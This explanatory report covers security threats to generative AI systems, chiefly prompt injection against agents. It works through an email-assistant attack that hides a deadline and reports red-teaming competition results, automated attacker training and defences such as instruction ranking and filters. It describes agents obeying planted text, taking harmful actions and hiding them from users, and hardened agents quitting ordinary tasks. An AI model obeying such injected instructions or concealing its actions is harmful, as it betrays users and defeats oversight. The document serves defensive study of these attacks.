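# Security threats to generative AI systems, and how threats and safeguards differ between health care, finance and transport

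## What is a generative AI system, and where can it be attacked?

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces new content, such as text, images, audio or computer code, resembling the material it learned from. Most systems now in use are built on a language model, which learns from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Some versions also accept images. A company that wants a language model to answer its customers builds software around the model, writes instructions for it, connects it to company records and often lets it operate other programs. The model and everything around it make up a generative AI system, and the organisation that puts the system to use, such as a hospital, a bank or an airline, is its deployer.

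In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out that different organisations often collect the data for a generative AI system, train the model, host it and build the application. A weakness in one popular model can therefore affect many applications, and each application adds weaknesses of its own.

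### The path of one request

Suppose an airline runs an assistant on its website, and a passenger with a cancelled flight types that she wants to travel the next morning.

Before she typed anything, the airline's developers wrote a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language covering the assistant's task, its tone and the refunds it may offer. The software places her message after those instructions. It then searches for useful material and adds what it finds, such as her booking, the fare rules and perhaps a page from a partner airline's website. Engineers call this step retrieval. The instructions, message and documents together form the context, which is everything the model reads before it answers.

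The model then produces text, which may be a reply to the passenger or a tool call. A tool call is a line in a fixed format that names a program and fills in its settings, such as the booking program with a flight number and a date. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the context. The model reads the whole context again, and the loop continues until there is an answer to send. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the same loop into six steps, of which retrieval and written reasoning before the tool call are optional.

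Of everything on this path, the airline writes only the system prompt and its own files. The rest is open to other people.

| Point on the path | What an outsider can bring in | In the airline's case |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | Text, files or images | A passenger's question, or a document she uploads |
| Retrieved documents | Text | A partner's web page, or a note that a travel agency left in the booking |
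| Model | Training data, or changes to the model itself | Web pages that the model's developer collected years earlier |
| Tools | Code | A seat-selection add-on from another company |
| Tool results | Text | A reply from a hotel's reservation system |
| Memory, if the system has one | Text from earlier conversations | A false statement from last month's chat |
| Answer | Text that other software displays or runs | A link that the passenger's browser opens |

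The model's answer, in the last row, is an easily overlooked point of attack. If a program puts the model's text on a web page, or runs it as a command with nobody checking, anyone who can steer the text can also steer that program. The training data is at the other end of the system, and the airline will never inspect it. Developers gather so much of it from the public web that, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, an attacker may be able to buy some of the web domains on a published list of training sources and change their content.

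Wang and colleagues sort these inputs by how much designers usually trust them. They class the system prompt and the user's message as trusted, and tool results as untrusted. They class retrieved files and training data as partly trusted, because most research assumes that they are clean but some does not. This classification suits a personal assistant working for its owner, but it suits the airline much less well, because some people using its website will try to get something they have no right to.

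### Instructions and data in one stream

SQL injection is an older, related problem. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program pastes whatever a visitor types into a form, such as a surname, straight into a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can then make the database do things its owner never intended. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the surname separately, so the database engine treats the surname only as a value, whatever it contains.

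A language model offers no such separation. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token is likely to come next. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the software for one such model encodes all the messages in a conversation as a single token sequence. Developers insert special tokens, which are reserved marks, to show where the user's or the assistant's turn begins. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these marks as delimiters that the model learns to parse. The model learns from examples how to treat the text after each mark, but nothing in its machinery forces it to treat the text that way.

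Developers can choose how to lay out the instructions and the material the model works on. PLaMo's developers considered giving the instructions a higher-ranking role and putting the material in the user's message. They decided instead to leave the instructions in the user's message and put the material under a separate label. Either layout can produce a useful model, and both put the material in the same sequence as the instructions.

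David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs against a job's requirements. One applicant hides a line of text in his CV telling the model to approve him. The recruiter supplied the CV as data, but the model may follow the hidden line as an instruction. This is an example of prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its deployer or user. The injection is indirect here because the text is in content that the system reads for someone else. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the system.

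Vassilev and colleagues liken the flaw to the one behind SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, accepts the similarity but considers the comparison dangerous because it encourages engineers to expect a similar fix, and he thinks there may never be one. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an old computer security term for a program that can be tricked into using its authority for the wrong person. The argument establishes that the flaw exists, but experiments are needed to measure how often attackers succeed in exploiting it.

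### What an attacker can damage

Security engineers usually sort harm by the property an attack violates. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it. It can fail when a system retrieves a document to summarise it in general terms. Vassilev and colleagues report that a user can sometimes get the full text just by asking.

Integrity means that data and behaviour stay as their rightful owners intended. An applicant who gets his CV approved by hiding a line of text in it violates integrity. Availability means that the system works when people need it. An attacker can violate availability by planting text that makes a model reason for so long that it answers late or not at all.

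Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on prompt injection attacks, from a search that ended in October 2025, and found that 30 covered attacks on integrity, 4 on confidentiality and 2 on availability. These figures reflect what researchers chose to study, so they are a poor guide to what a hospital or a bank should fear most. The categories also overlap in practice, since an attacker who wants data may first take over the model's actions and then use them to send the data out.

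Besides attacks on the three traditional properties, NIST's taxonomy includes misuse enablement, in which someone gets around the restrictions a provider has placed on a model's output. A user's attempt to do this is usually called a jailbreak. The airline's records may stay safe and its assistant may serve every other passenger as before, but whatever the model helped to make can harm the people it is used against.

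### Where the attacker stands

An attacker's options depend a good deal on their position. The most obvious position is that of a user, who can send the system messages and see its replies. NIST calls this query access. A passenger might use it to seek a refund that the fare rules forbid, or to get the system to reveal someone else's booking.

An attacker can target a system without ever using it, by changing a document, web page or email that will later enter its context. NIST calls this capability resource control. The job applicant with the doctored CV is one such attacker, and the victim is the recruiter, who is using the system in good faith and sees nothing odd on the page.

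A supplier provides some part of the system, such as training data, the model or an add-on. The supplier may be dishonest, or it may be a victim whose product someone altered along the way. NIST distinguishes control over training data from control over the model, which is the power to change its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). A compromised tool can both run malicious code and return text that injects instructions into the model's context, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

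An outsider can also use a model as a tool against somebody else, for help with a fraud or a break-in. Any capable model will do, so he may have no interest in the airline's assistant. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examined accounts that it had found misusing Claude for cyberattacks, in data running to March 2026. It matched their activity to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of intruders' methods kept by the US research organisation MITRE, and counted 13,873 actions across 482 techniques. The actions covered all 14 of the catalogue's broad categories of attacker goal. The figures include only accounts that Anthropic caught, so they are better evidence of the breadth of such misuse than of how common it is.

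One person can hold several of these positions. The passenger who chats with the assistant is a user. If she then sends a letter of complaint and a different assistant summarises it for the airline's staff, she is also an author of content.

### From answering to acting

A system that only answers can mislead its users or tell them things they should not know. This can be serious, but most of the consequences still depend on a person acting on the text. An agent, a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, can act with much less human involvement. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email agent that, while sorting the inbox, reads a message from an unknown sender containing hidden instructions. The agent then collects sensitive messages and forwards them to the attacker, although the user has done nothing except receive an email.

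David C's rule for judging how much damage an attack could do is to imagine giving the attacker direct access to every tool the model can call, and to take the worst outcome. By this measure, the damage depends less on the model than on what the deployer has connected to it. Injected text that does little in a closed-off agent with narrow permissions could lead to stolen data or unauthorised system changes in an agent with broad access to files and stored passwords. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes agents as valuable targets for intruders already inside a network because agents commonly hold more permissions than standard user accounts.

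Some practitioners look for a combination of abilities they call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The email agent has all three. The airline's assistant would too if it could open bookings, read partners' web pages and send messages.

An agent with memory can store a false statement and keep acting on it long after the source document is gone. It can also pass the statement to other agents that share its work. Even without an attacker, an agent can cause harm by carrying out a reasonable request in a way the user never meant. The Frontier Model Forum's brief focuses on attacks but notes that many of the same controls are relevant to such accidents. Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions, though the results are hard to predict, and deployers can set firm limits on the files, programs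 and network connections that an agent may reach.

### The public catalogues

Several organisations keep public catalogues of these dangers. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for lists of the ten most serious risks in a given kind of software. Its list for applications built on language models reached its third edition in August 2026. Experts ranked the risks in earlier editions using their own judgement, but for this one OWASP (2026) also checked that judgement against thousands of real incidents. The two did not always match. Prompt injection ranked first for the third time running, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that relatively few recorded incidents involve it. The experts may overrate it, or victims may often fail to notice which piece of text caused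 the problem. A count of known incidents cannot distinguish between these explanations.

OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents in December 2025, with input from more than 100 contributors. It covers how attackers can use an agent's tools, identity and permissions against its owner.

The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, published in March 2025, catalogues attacks on all kinds of machine learning, including older predictive systems. For example, an attacker can alter a stop sign so that a car's image recognition reads it as a speed limit sign. The taxonomy classifies each attack by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It does not cover ordinary inaccuracy that no attacker caused. NIST also declines to set an acceptable level of risk, which it says depends on how the system is used.

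The 2026.07 release of ATLAS lists 16 goals that an attacker may pursue over the course of an attack, from gathering information about a target to damaging it, and the techniques used to achieve them. MITRE labels techniques "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized" according to the strength of the evidence. It now releases the catalogue monthly, and coverage of agents and language models has grown quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project whose contributors included JPMorganChase and HCA Healthcare added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

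ATLAS is easy to confuse with ATT&CK, MITRE's older and more general catalogue, which covers intrusions into computer networks of every kind. ATT&CK increasingly includes cases in which intruders use AI. The additions listed in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October include an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

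## How does prompt injection work, and how often does it succeed?

An email assistant, for example, reads text written by strangers. Suppose that Maria, who manages contracts at a building firm, asks her assistant each morning to summarise her new messages. One day, what looks like an ordinary advertisement contains a paragraph of instructions for the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

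1. The software places the firm's system prompt and Maria's request in the context, and the model produces a tool call that fetches the new messages.
2. The mail program returns the messages, and the software adds their full text to the context, including the advertisement.
3. The model continues the sequence. It will probably just write the summary. But the context now contains two requests, and nothing in the model's machinery makes the stranger's request less binding than Maria's, so the model may produce a tool call that marks the deadline message as read.
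4. The mail program carries out the call. The command is valid and comes from an assistant that has permission to change Maria's mailbox.
5. The model writes a summary that omits the deadline. Maria sees a tidy list and has no reason to look further.

This is an indirect injection, and the stranger needed only Maria's email address. In a direct injection, an employee might tell the assistant that the firm's rule against opening other people's mailboxes no longer applies, then ask for the director's email. He needs an account to do this, and his messages may leave a record under his name.

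Indirect injection also takes less effort to spread. One text planted in a public web page or shared document can compromise any agent that reads it, as Anthropic points out in the system card for its model Claude Opus 5 (a system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests). The attacker doesn't have to know who the victims are.

At step 3, the model obeys the planted text with some probability, which depends on the model, the task and the text itself. Researchers estimate this probability by having people attempt attacks.

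### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Maria's missed deadline is based on a scenario from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 participants attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes.

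The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent used tools for work such as shopping, health care or finance. In 15 it wrote or reviewed code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, which developers call computer use. Each scenario had one blank in a place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email or a comment in a code file. The participant filled in the blank, and the agent then had one turn to respond, during which it could make several tool calls.

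To count as successful, an attack normally had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the specified harmful action, and a language model scored whether the agent's final reply gave no sign of the injection or the action. The organisers added the second check because users tend to look only at the final reply. Many products also show a log of tool calls, but the logs are too long for most people to inspect. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, seven used only the first, and two used only the second.

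After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the per-model results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

An attack counts as successful here only if the model also hides the harmful action, so these rates are lower than the rates at which models took the action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16% of attempts, but hid it well enough in only about half of those cases. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 took it in 1% to 3% of attempts. Staff who read every reply closely would catch some of these attacks, but perhaps only after the agent had sent the money or deleted the file.

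More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, both score around 85% on a test of graduate-level science questions, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across the 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between capability and resistance, which could have been due to chance. They attributed more of the difference in resistance to how each developer trains its models.

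Gray Swan then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much less resistant model, worked on Opus 4.5. An attack that works on the most resistant model will therefore probably work on others. Many attacks also failed when Gray Swan repeated them on the same model, so any single result depends partly on chance.

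Some attacks worked on many targets with almost no changes. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, though not necessarily in all 21 on any one model. This suggests that the models share a weakness, and Dziemian and colleagues point to the way developers train them to follow instructions. The researchers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. None was far more successful than the others, and the best succeeded 4.3% of the time.

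### Why the result is an upper bound

Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew the exact tool call they had to bring about. A real attacker would usually lack this knowledge. The stranger who wrote to Maria, for example, would have to guess that she uses an assistant, that it can mark messages as read and that a contract deadline is waiting in her inbox. The organisers also asked for any filters around the models to be switched off. Because of what participants knew, Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks.

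The bound holds only for attacks of this form, in which participants could not respond to what the agent did and lead it further over several turns, as a patient attacker might. The rates are also averages over all participants, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. A deployer facing one of those people should expect a higher rate. Even a low rate matters for an agent that handles thousands of outside inputs a day, although the number of successful attacks also depends on how many of those inputs are hostile.

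Gray Swan had already held a larger competition, the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge. (Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its faults.) *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attempted about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 scenarios in March and April 2025. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, and participants got every model to break its rules repeatedly in every kind of harmful behaviour tested. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%.

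The 27.1% rate and the Arena's 3.2% were calculated differently, so they don't show that models became eight times safer between the two competitions. Zou and colleagues divided successes by user sessions, each of which could contain many attempts. Divided by attempts, their overall rate is about 3.4%. The later competition also required concealment and used different scenarios and models.

### What happens when the attacker tries again

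An attacker who fails can reword the text and send it again. If every try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, then all of *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Claude Opus 4.5, now several releases old, is a useful test of the formula because its attack success rates after 1, 10 and 100 tries are public. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time. With *p* = 0.047, the formula gives 38% after 10 tries and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

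The formula fails because the 4.7% is an average over scenarios of unequal difficulty. The average would be the same if, out of 100 scenarios, 37 resisted every attack and each try worked 7.5% of the time in the other 63. An attacker would then break about 34 of the 100 scenarios after ten tries at each and about 63 after a hundred, but could never break the remaining 37. This example is invented, but its results come very close to the measured ones. Other mixtures would fit too, and real scenarios surely don't fall into two groups, but any spread in difficulty makes repeated tries succeed less often than the formula predicts. Tries that repeat one idea in different words would lower the success rate further.

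Gray Swan's newer benchmark shows the same pattern. Its 1,130 attacks on 28 scenarios come from a later round of the Arena and were chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 gives the results after one try and after 15.

| Model | After 1 try | After 15 tries, if independent | After 15 tries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
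| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3% | 2.0% |

The calculated figures for the two Claude models are rough because rounding matters a good deal when *p* is this small. Still, a buyer would underestimate all three risks by looking only at the first column and overestimate them by relying on the formula.

In computer-use tests, an automated attacker made 200 tries at each of 14 scenarios against Opus 5 and succeeded in 0.54% of them, or about 15 times. All the successes came in one scenario. If the tries had been independent and equally hard, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about two thirds of the scenarios. The 0.54% average therefore greatly understates the risk for a deployer whose agent performs that one task, and overstates it for the other 13.

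Repeated attempts are riskier for the attacker, because each failure is another chance for someone to notice. He can avoid some of that risk by sending one text to many people instead of many texts to Maria. If the recipients all use the same model for similar tasks, their assistants may well respond alike, so he could fail almost everywhere or succeed on a large scale.

### What developers publish about their models

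Opus 5 had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any model that Anthropic compared on the Gray Swan benchmark. The best model from another developer was Muse Spark, at 16.5% after 15 tries. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but tested rivals' models through their public services, which may have included safeguards. If anything, this favoured the rivals. Anthropic proposed the original competition, although Gray Swan ran it and wrote the report.

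Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, sees the figures as a sign that developers are getting much better at blocking injection in specific cases, but maintains that nobody can prevent it in general. One of his readers objected that the paper he relied on concerns jailbreaks, and that a model built differently might be able to keep trusted and untrusted text separate. The benchmark cannot settle whether general prevention is possible in principle, because a rate of 0.2% on known attacks is compatible with either view.

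Anthropic warns against relying on fixed sets of attacks to test models, because a model may resist those attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones, so it also reports tests with attackers that adapt. The following rates are for models without additional safeguards, using extended thinking, in which they write out their reasoning before acting.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
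| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

No model is the safest at every task. Mythos 5 is about as robust as the other two newer models when it writes code, but almost a third of the attacks succeed when it browses. Sonnet 5 has the lowest attack success rates in coding and browsing but is less robust than Opus 5 when it operates a computer. Turning off extended thinking raises the rate for Opus 4.8 to 17.44% in coding but lowers it to 17.8% in browsing.

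The columns differ partly because Anthropic used different attackers. It tested coding and computer use with an automated attacker that had 200 tries per scenario, and browsing with professional red-teamers' attacks, with 10 tries per scenario. Comparing columns therefore doesn't show how dangerous browsing itself is. Comparing models within a column is more reliable, and their ranking changes from one column to the next.

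An older model showed an even wider gap. According to VentureBeat's account of a February 2026 system card, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, with 200 attempts and no safeguards. When the same model operated a computer with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A bank could therefore have learned very little from the coding score about the risk of letting the model operate staff computers.

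The way a developer tests can matter as much as the setting. Opus 4.5 alone has at least four published rates:

- 0.5% in the Arena, where people of every level of skill attacked it and had to stay hidden
- 2.5% when Gray Swan reran attacks that had already beaten some model
- 4.7% for one strong attack from Gray Swan's earlier benchmark
- 8.0% in Anthropic's browser tests, without safeguards, against an automated attacker that combined many known techniques

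Each of these rates applies to a particular attacker and task, so none is the general success rate, and a rate quoted without those details means little.

Which of OpenAI's models looks safest also depends on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red, an automated attacker OpenAI trained to find injections, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05% of direct attacks. In OpenAI's indirect tests, the average success rate was 3.77% against Sol, compared with 3.32% and 2.94% against its sister models Terra and Luna. The order was reversed on the Gray Swan benchmark, where the rates after 15 tries were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

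Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, vary even more widely. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 11 of them in two sets of simulated tasks. The researchers planted the same message, in which the attacker poses as the user, in material that the agent read. In both sets, the message succeeded less than 1% of the time against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, but it succeeded against Inkling 1T 43.4% of the time in one set and 45.4% in the other.

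The low scores come from a single, unchanging attack, so they may be weak evidence that a model is secure. The fixed message succeeded against Beam, Reflection AI's own model, 3.1% and 3.6% of the time. When Gray Swan's automated attacker could adapt, individual attempts still seldom worked, but it eventually succeeded in most scenarios. A model can also score low because it often fails to complete tasks. Nemotron 3 Ultra obeyed the planted message only 1.2% of the time in the first set, but without any attack it completed just 61% of its ordinary tasks in that set and 22% in the second.

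Developers have since released stronger models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one model on 9 November. Their system card again has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of its current GPT-6.2 Astra, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. But jailbreak resistance concerns what users ask for and isn't a measure of how often attacks hidden in text such as an email succeed.

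Nobody can safely infer how often prompt injection will succeed against a model from the rate for an older, related model. Even within the same generation, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 have success rates of 0.93% and 29.7% for browsing. A hospital or airline considering Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra needs results for that model, in the setting where it will be used and against an attacker who adapts.

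### Injection outside the laboratory

All these rates describe what happens once someone attacks. There is much less public evidence on how often attacks occur.

Researchers have broken into many products already in use. Dziemian and colleagues cite a series of demonstrations by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. In 2024 he used an injection to get personal information out of Microsoft Copilot, and planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory so that data would keep leaking in later conversations. In 2025 he published attacks on OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator and the coding agent Devin. Other researchers have built injections that copy themselves from one AI application to the next, like a computer worm.

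Demonstrations like these are strong evidence that the weakness existed in finished products as well as in simulated inboxes. But researchers carried out these attacks to find faults they could report, and the demonstrations do not establish that a thief ever used the same method.

Evidence of criminal use seems scarcer. Prompt injection is OWASP's top-ranked risk, but few incidents have been recorded. Criminals may still have easier methods, such as sending Maria herself a fraudulent email, which requires no knowledge of her software and which they have practised for decades.

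The Arena also makes it plausible that victims miss attacks, since participants produced thousands that left no sign in the agent's reply. In Maria's case, the deadline message is in her inbox, marked as read, and she would most likely blame herself for forgetting it. To discover the cause, someone would have to find one odd tool call in the assistant's log and trace it to a paragraph in an advertisement, and few firms have a reason to do that.

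A systematic search of agents' logs for actions that no user asked for could help distinguish between the two explanations. If criminals rarely attempt prompt injection, nearly all of those actions should be ordinary mistakes, but if victims are missing the attacks, planted text should be behind some of them.

Competitions are becoming more realistic. Gray Swan has held further rounds of the Arena through 2026, most recently in August, and has since opened a three-week contest against the agent software that developers ship. Reflection AI, one of the sponsors, calls it the largest and most realistic exercise of its kind. The results should give deployers better estimates of how often attacks on finished products succeed, though the attackers will still be people the developers invited.

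## How well do defences against prompt injection hold up?

Maria's firm could protect her email assistant in four ways. It could choose a model trained to ignore instructions in strangers' messages, or add filters that check what the model reads and what it tries to do. It could design the software so that the part that plans the assistant's actions never receives text from outsiders. It could also accept that the assistant will sometimes obey a stranger, and limit the harm that follows. Training and filters make a successful attack less likely, while the other two approaches can rule out some outcomes altogether, though usually by removing something the assistant could do before.

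### Training the model to rank its sources

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, an approach it calls the instruction hierarchy. System messages rank highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool results (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). The software labels each input with its rank, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. Maria's request for a summary comes from the user, while the advertisement reached the model as a tool result. A well-trained model should therefore mention the advertisement in the summary and leave the deadline message alone.

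Like the marks between turns, these labels don't enforce anything, and how reliably the model follows them depends on the attacks used in its training. According to Wallace and colleagues, collections of attacks from human testers and other existing sources are too small, and a model can learn to resist the patterns in such a collection but remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. OpenAI therefore trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, which started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned by attacking a group of other models, the defenders, which were learning at the same time. With an inbox like Maria's, one round would go as follows.

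1. The training software chooses a task (summarise the new messages), a defender, and a place where an outsider could write, such as the body of an email. It also gives GPT-Red a harmful goal.
2. GPT-Red drafts a text, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises.
3. GPT-Red submits its final version. Automatic checks throw it out, with no reward, if it alters anything that a real outsider could not reach.
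4. The defender works through the task with the planted text in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the summary.
6. The software adjusts both models according to their rewards.

Without the reward for finishing the summary, a defender could get a perfect score by refusing to read email. In early trials with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow family of attacks, so OpenAI added defenders with different weaknesses. The whole run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage (training by trial and reward) of a recent GPT-5 model.

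The resulting attacker found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a replica of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). It also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One class of direct attack worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. In the replica of the Arena, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded.

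A model may do well only against the attacker it trained with, so Wallace and colleagues ran a harder test. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back some datasets and all of agentic coding from training. GPT-5.6's average resistance in these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. That is a large improvement on earlier models, but many strong attacks still work, and Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". GPT-Red has also been trained less on images and on attacks that take several turns.

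Outside testers found more weakness than OpenAI's headline figures show. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests by Trajectory Labs in which 19.03% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol when it ran with full access to its tools. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and commissioned the tests, so a buyer might want to see them repeated. Still, they are more relevant to Maria, whose problem is indirect attacks, than OpenAI's figure of 0.05%, which was for direct attacks by GPT-Red.

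Training a model on more attacks does not necessarily protect it better. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers from universities in Canada, China and Sweden ran two automated attackers against the same small model on 560 tasks. One succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while the other succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection and then tested each version with three attacks not used in the training. At worst, attackers hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the version trained on the smaller one.

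Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose known weak spots, but the larger collection did worse in three of their four set-ups. They attribute this to attackers tending to reword a trick that works, so the model trains against thousands of copies of a few attacks. Their system, PIPETTE, gives the attacker extra reward for using a new technique. Against models trained this way, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on AgentDojo, a public test bed of everyday agent tasks. Attackers that could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

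Training can also make an assistant less useful. Zorz notes that agents hardened by standard methods may learn to quit whenever something looks suspicious. A stranger could then deprive Maria of her summary by sending an odd message. PIPETTE is meant to avoid this by training the agent to check, before each action, whether it serves the user's request. The hardened model completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%. OpenAI likewise found no loss of ability in GPT-5.6, so developers seem able to avoid this problem if they reward finished work as well as resistance to attacks.

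### Filters on what comes in and what goes out

A filter is a separate check that runs alongside the model. An input filter examines Maria's messages before the model acts on them, and an output filter examines the model's tool calls or replies. The simplest filters search for known phrases. David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Most current filters are trained models, which can detect an instruction in unfamiliar words but can also miss it or raise a false alarm.

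Anthropic's auto mode, a setting in several of its products, combines both kinds. Programs called probes scan tool results for planted instructions. A classifier then reviews each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. With Maria's inbox, a probe might flag the paragraph in the advertisement. If it didn't, the classifier might block the call to mark a message as read because nobody had asked for that, or it might allow the call because it does no obvious damage and is easy to undo. If the model only left the deadline out of the summary, there would be no tool call to block.

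Anthropic publishes attack success rates with and without these safeguards. The rates below are the share of all attempts that succeeded against models using extended thinking.

| Setting and safeguard | Model | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing, auto mode | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Browsing, auto mode | Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Browsing, auto mode | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
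| Coding, probes only | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Coding, probes only | Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% |
| Computer use, probes only | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Computer use, probes only | Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% |

Auto mode provided nearly all the protection for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in the browser. Probes alone provided much less. For Opus 4.8, they removed about 70% of successful attacks in coding and under 30% in computer use, where attackers broke 7 of the 14 scenarios without probes and 8 with them. Safeguards also gave limited protection to an older model, Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer. VentureBeat reports that they lowered the chance of a breach within 200 tries from 78.6% to 57.1%.

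Filters have improved, though. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser in late 2025, the original safeguards lowered the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while a new set lowered it to 1.4%. Meta found that two filters for its open-weight models together lowered the rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%, according to VentureBeat.

No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. If each scenario independently had a chance *p* of being broken in ten attempts, all *n* scenarios would hold with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. That probability is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which is 2.3% for 129 scenarios. The result is therefore compatible with an attacker breaking about one similar scenario in 43, given ten tries. It is still an excellent result, but it only covers scenarios and attackers like the ones in the test.

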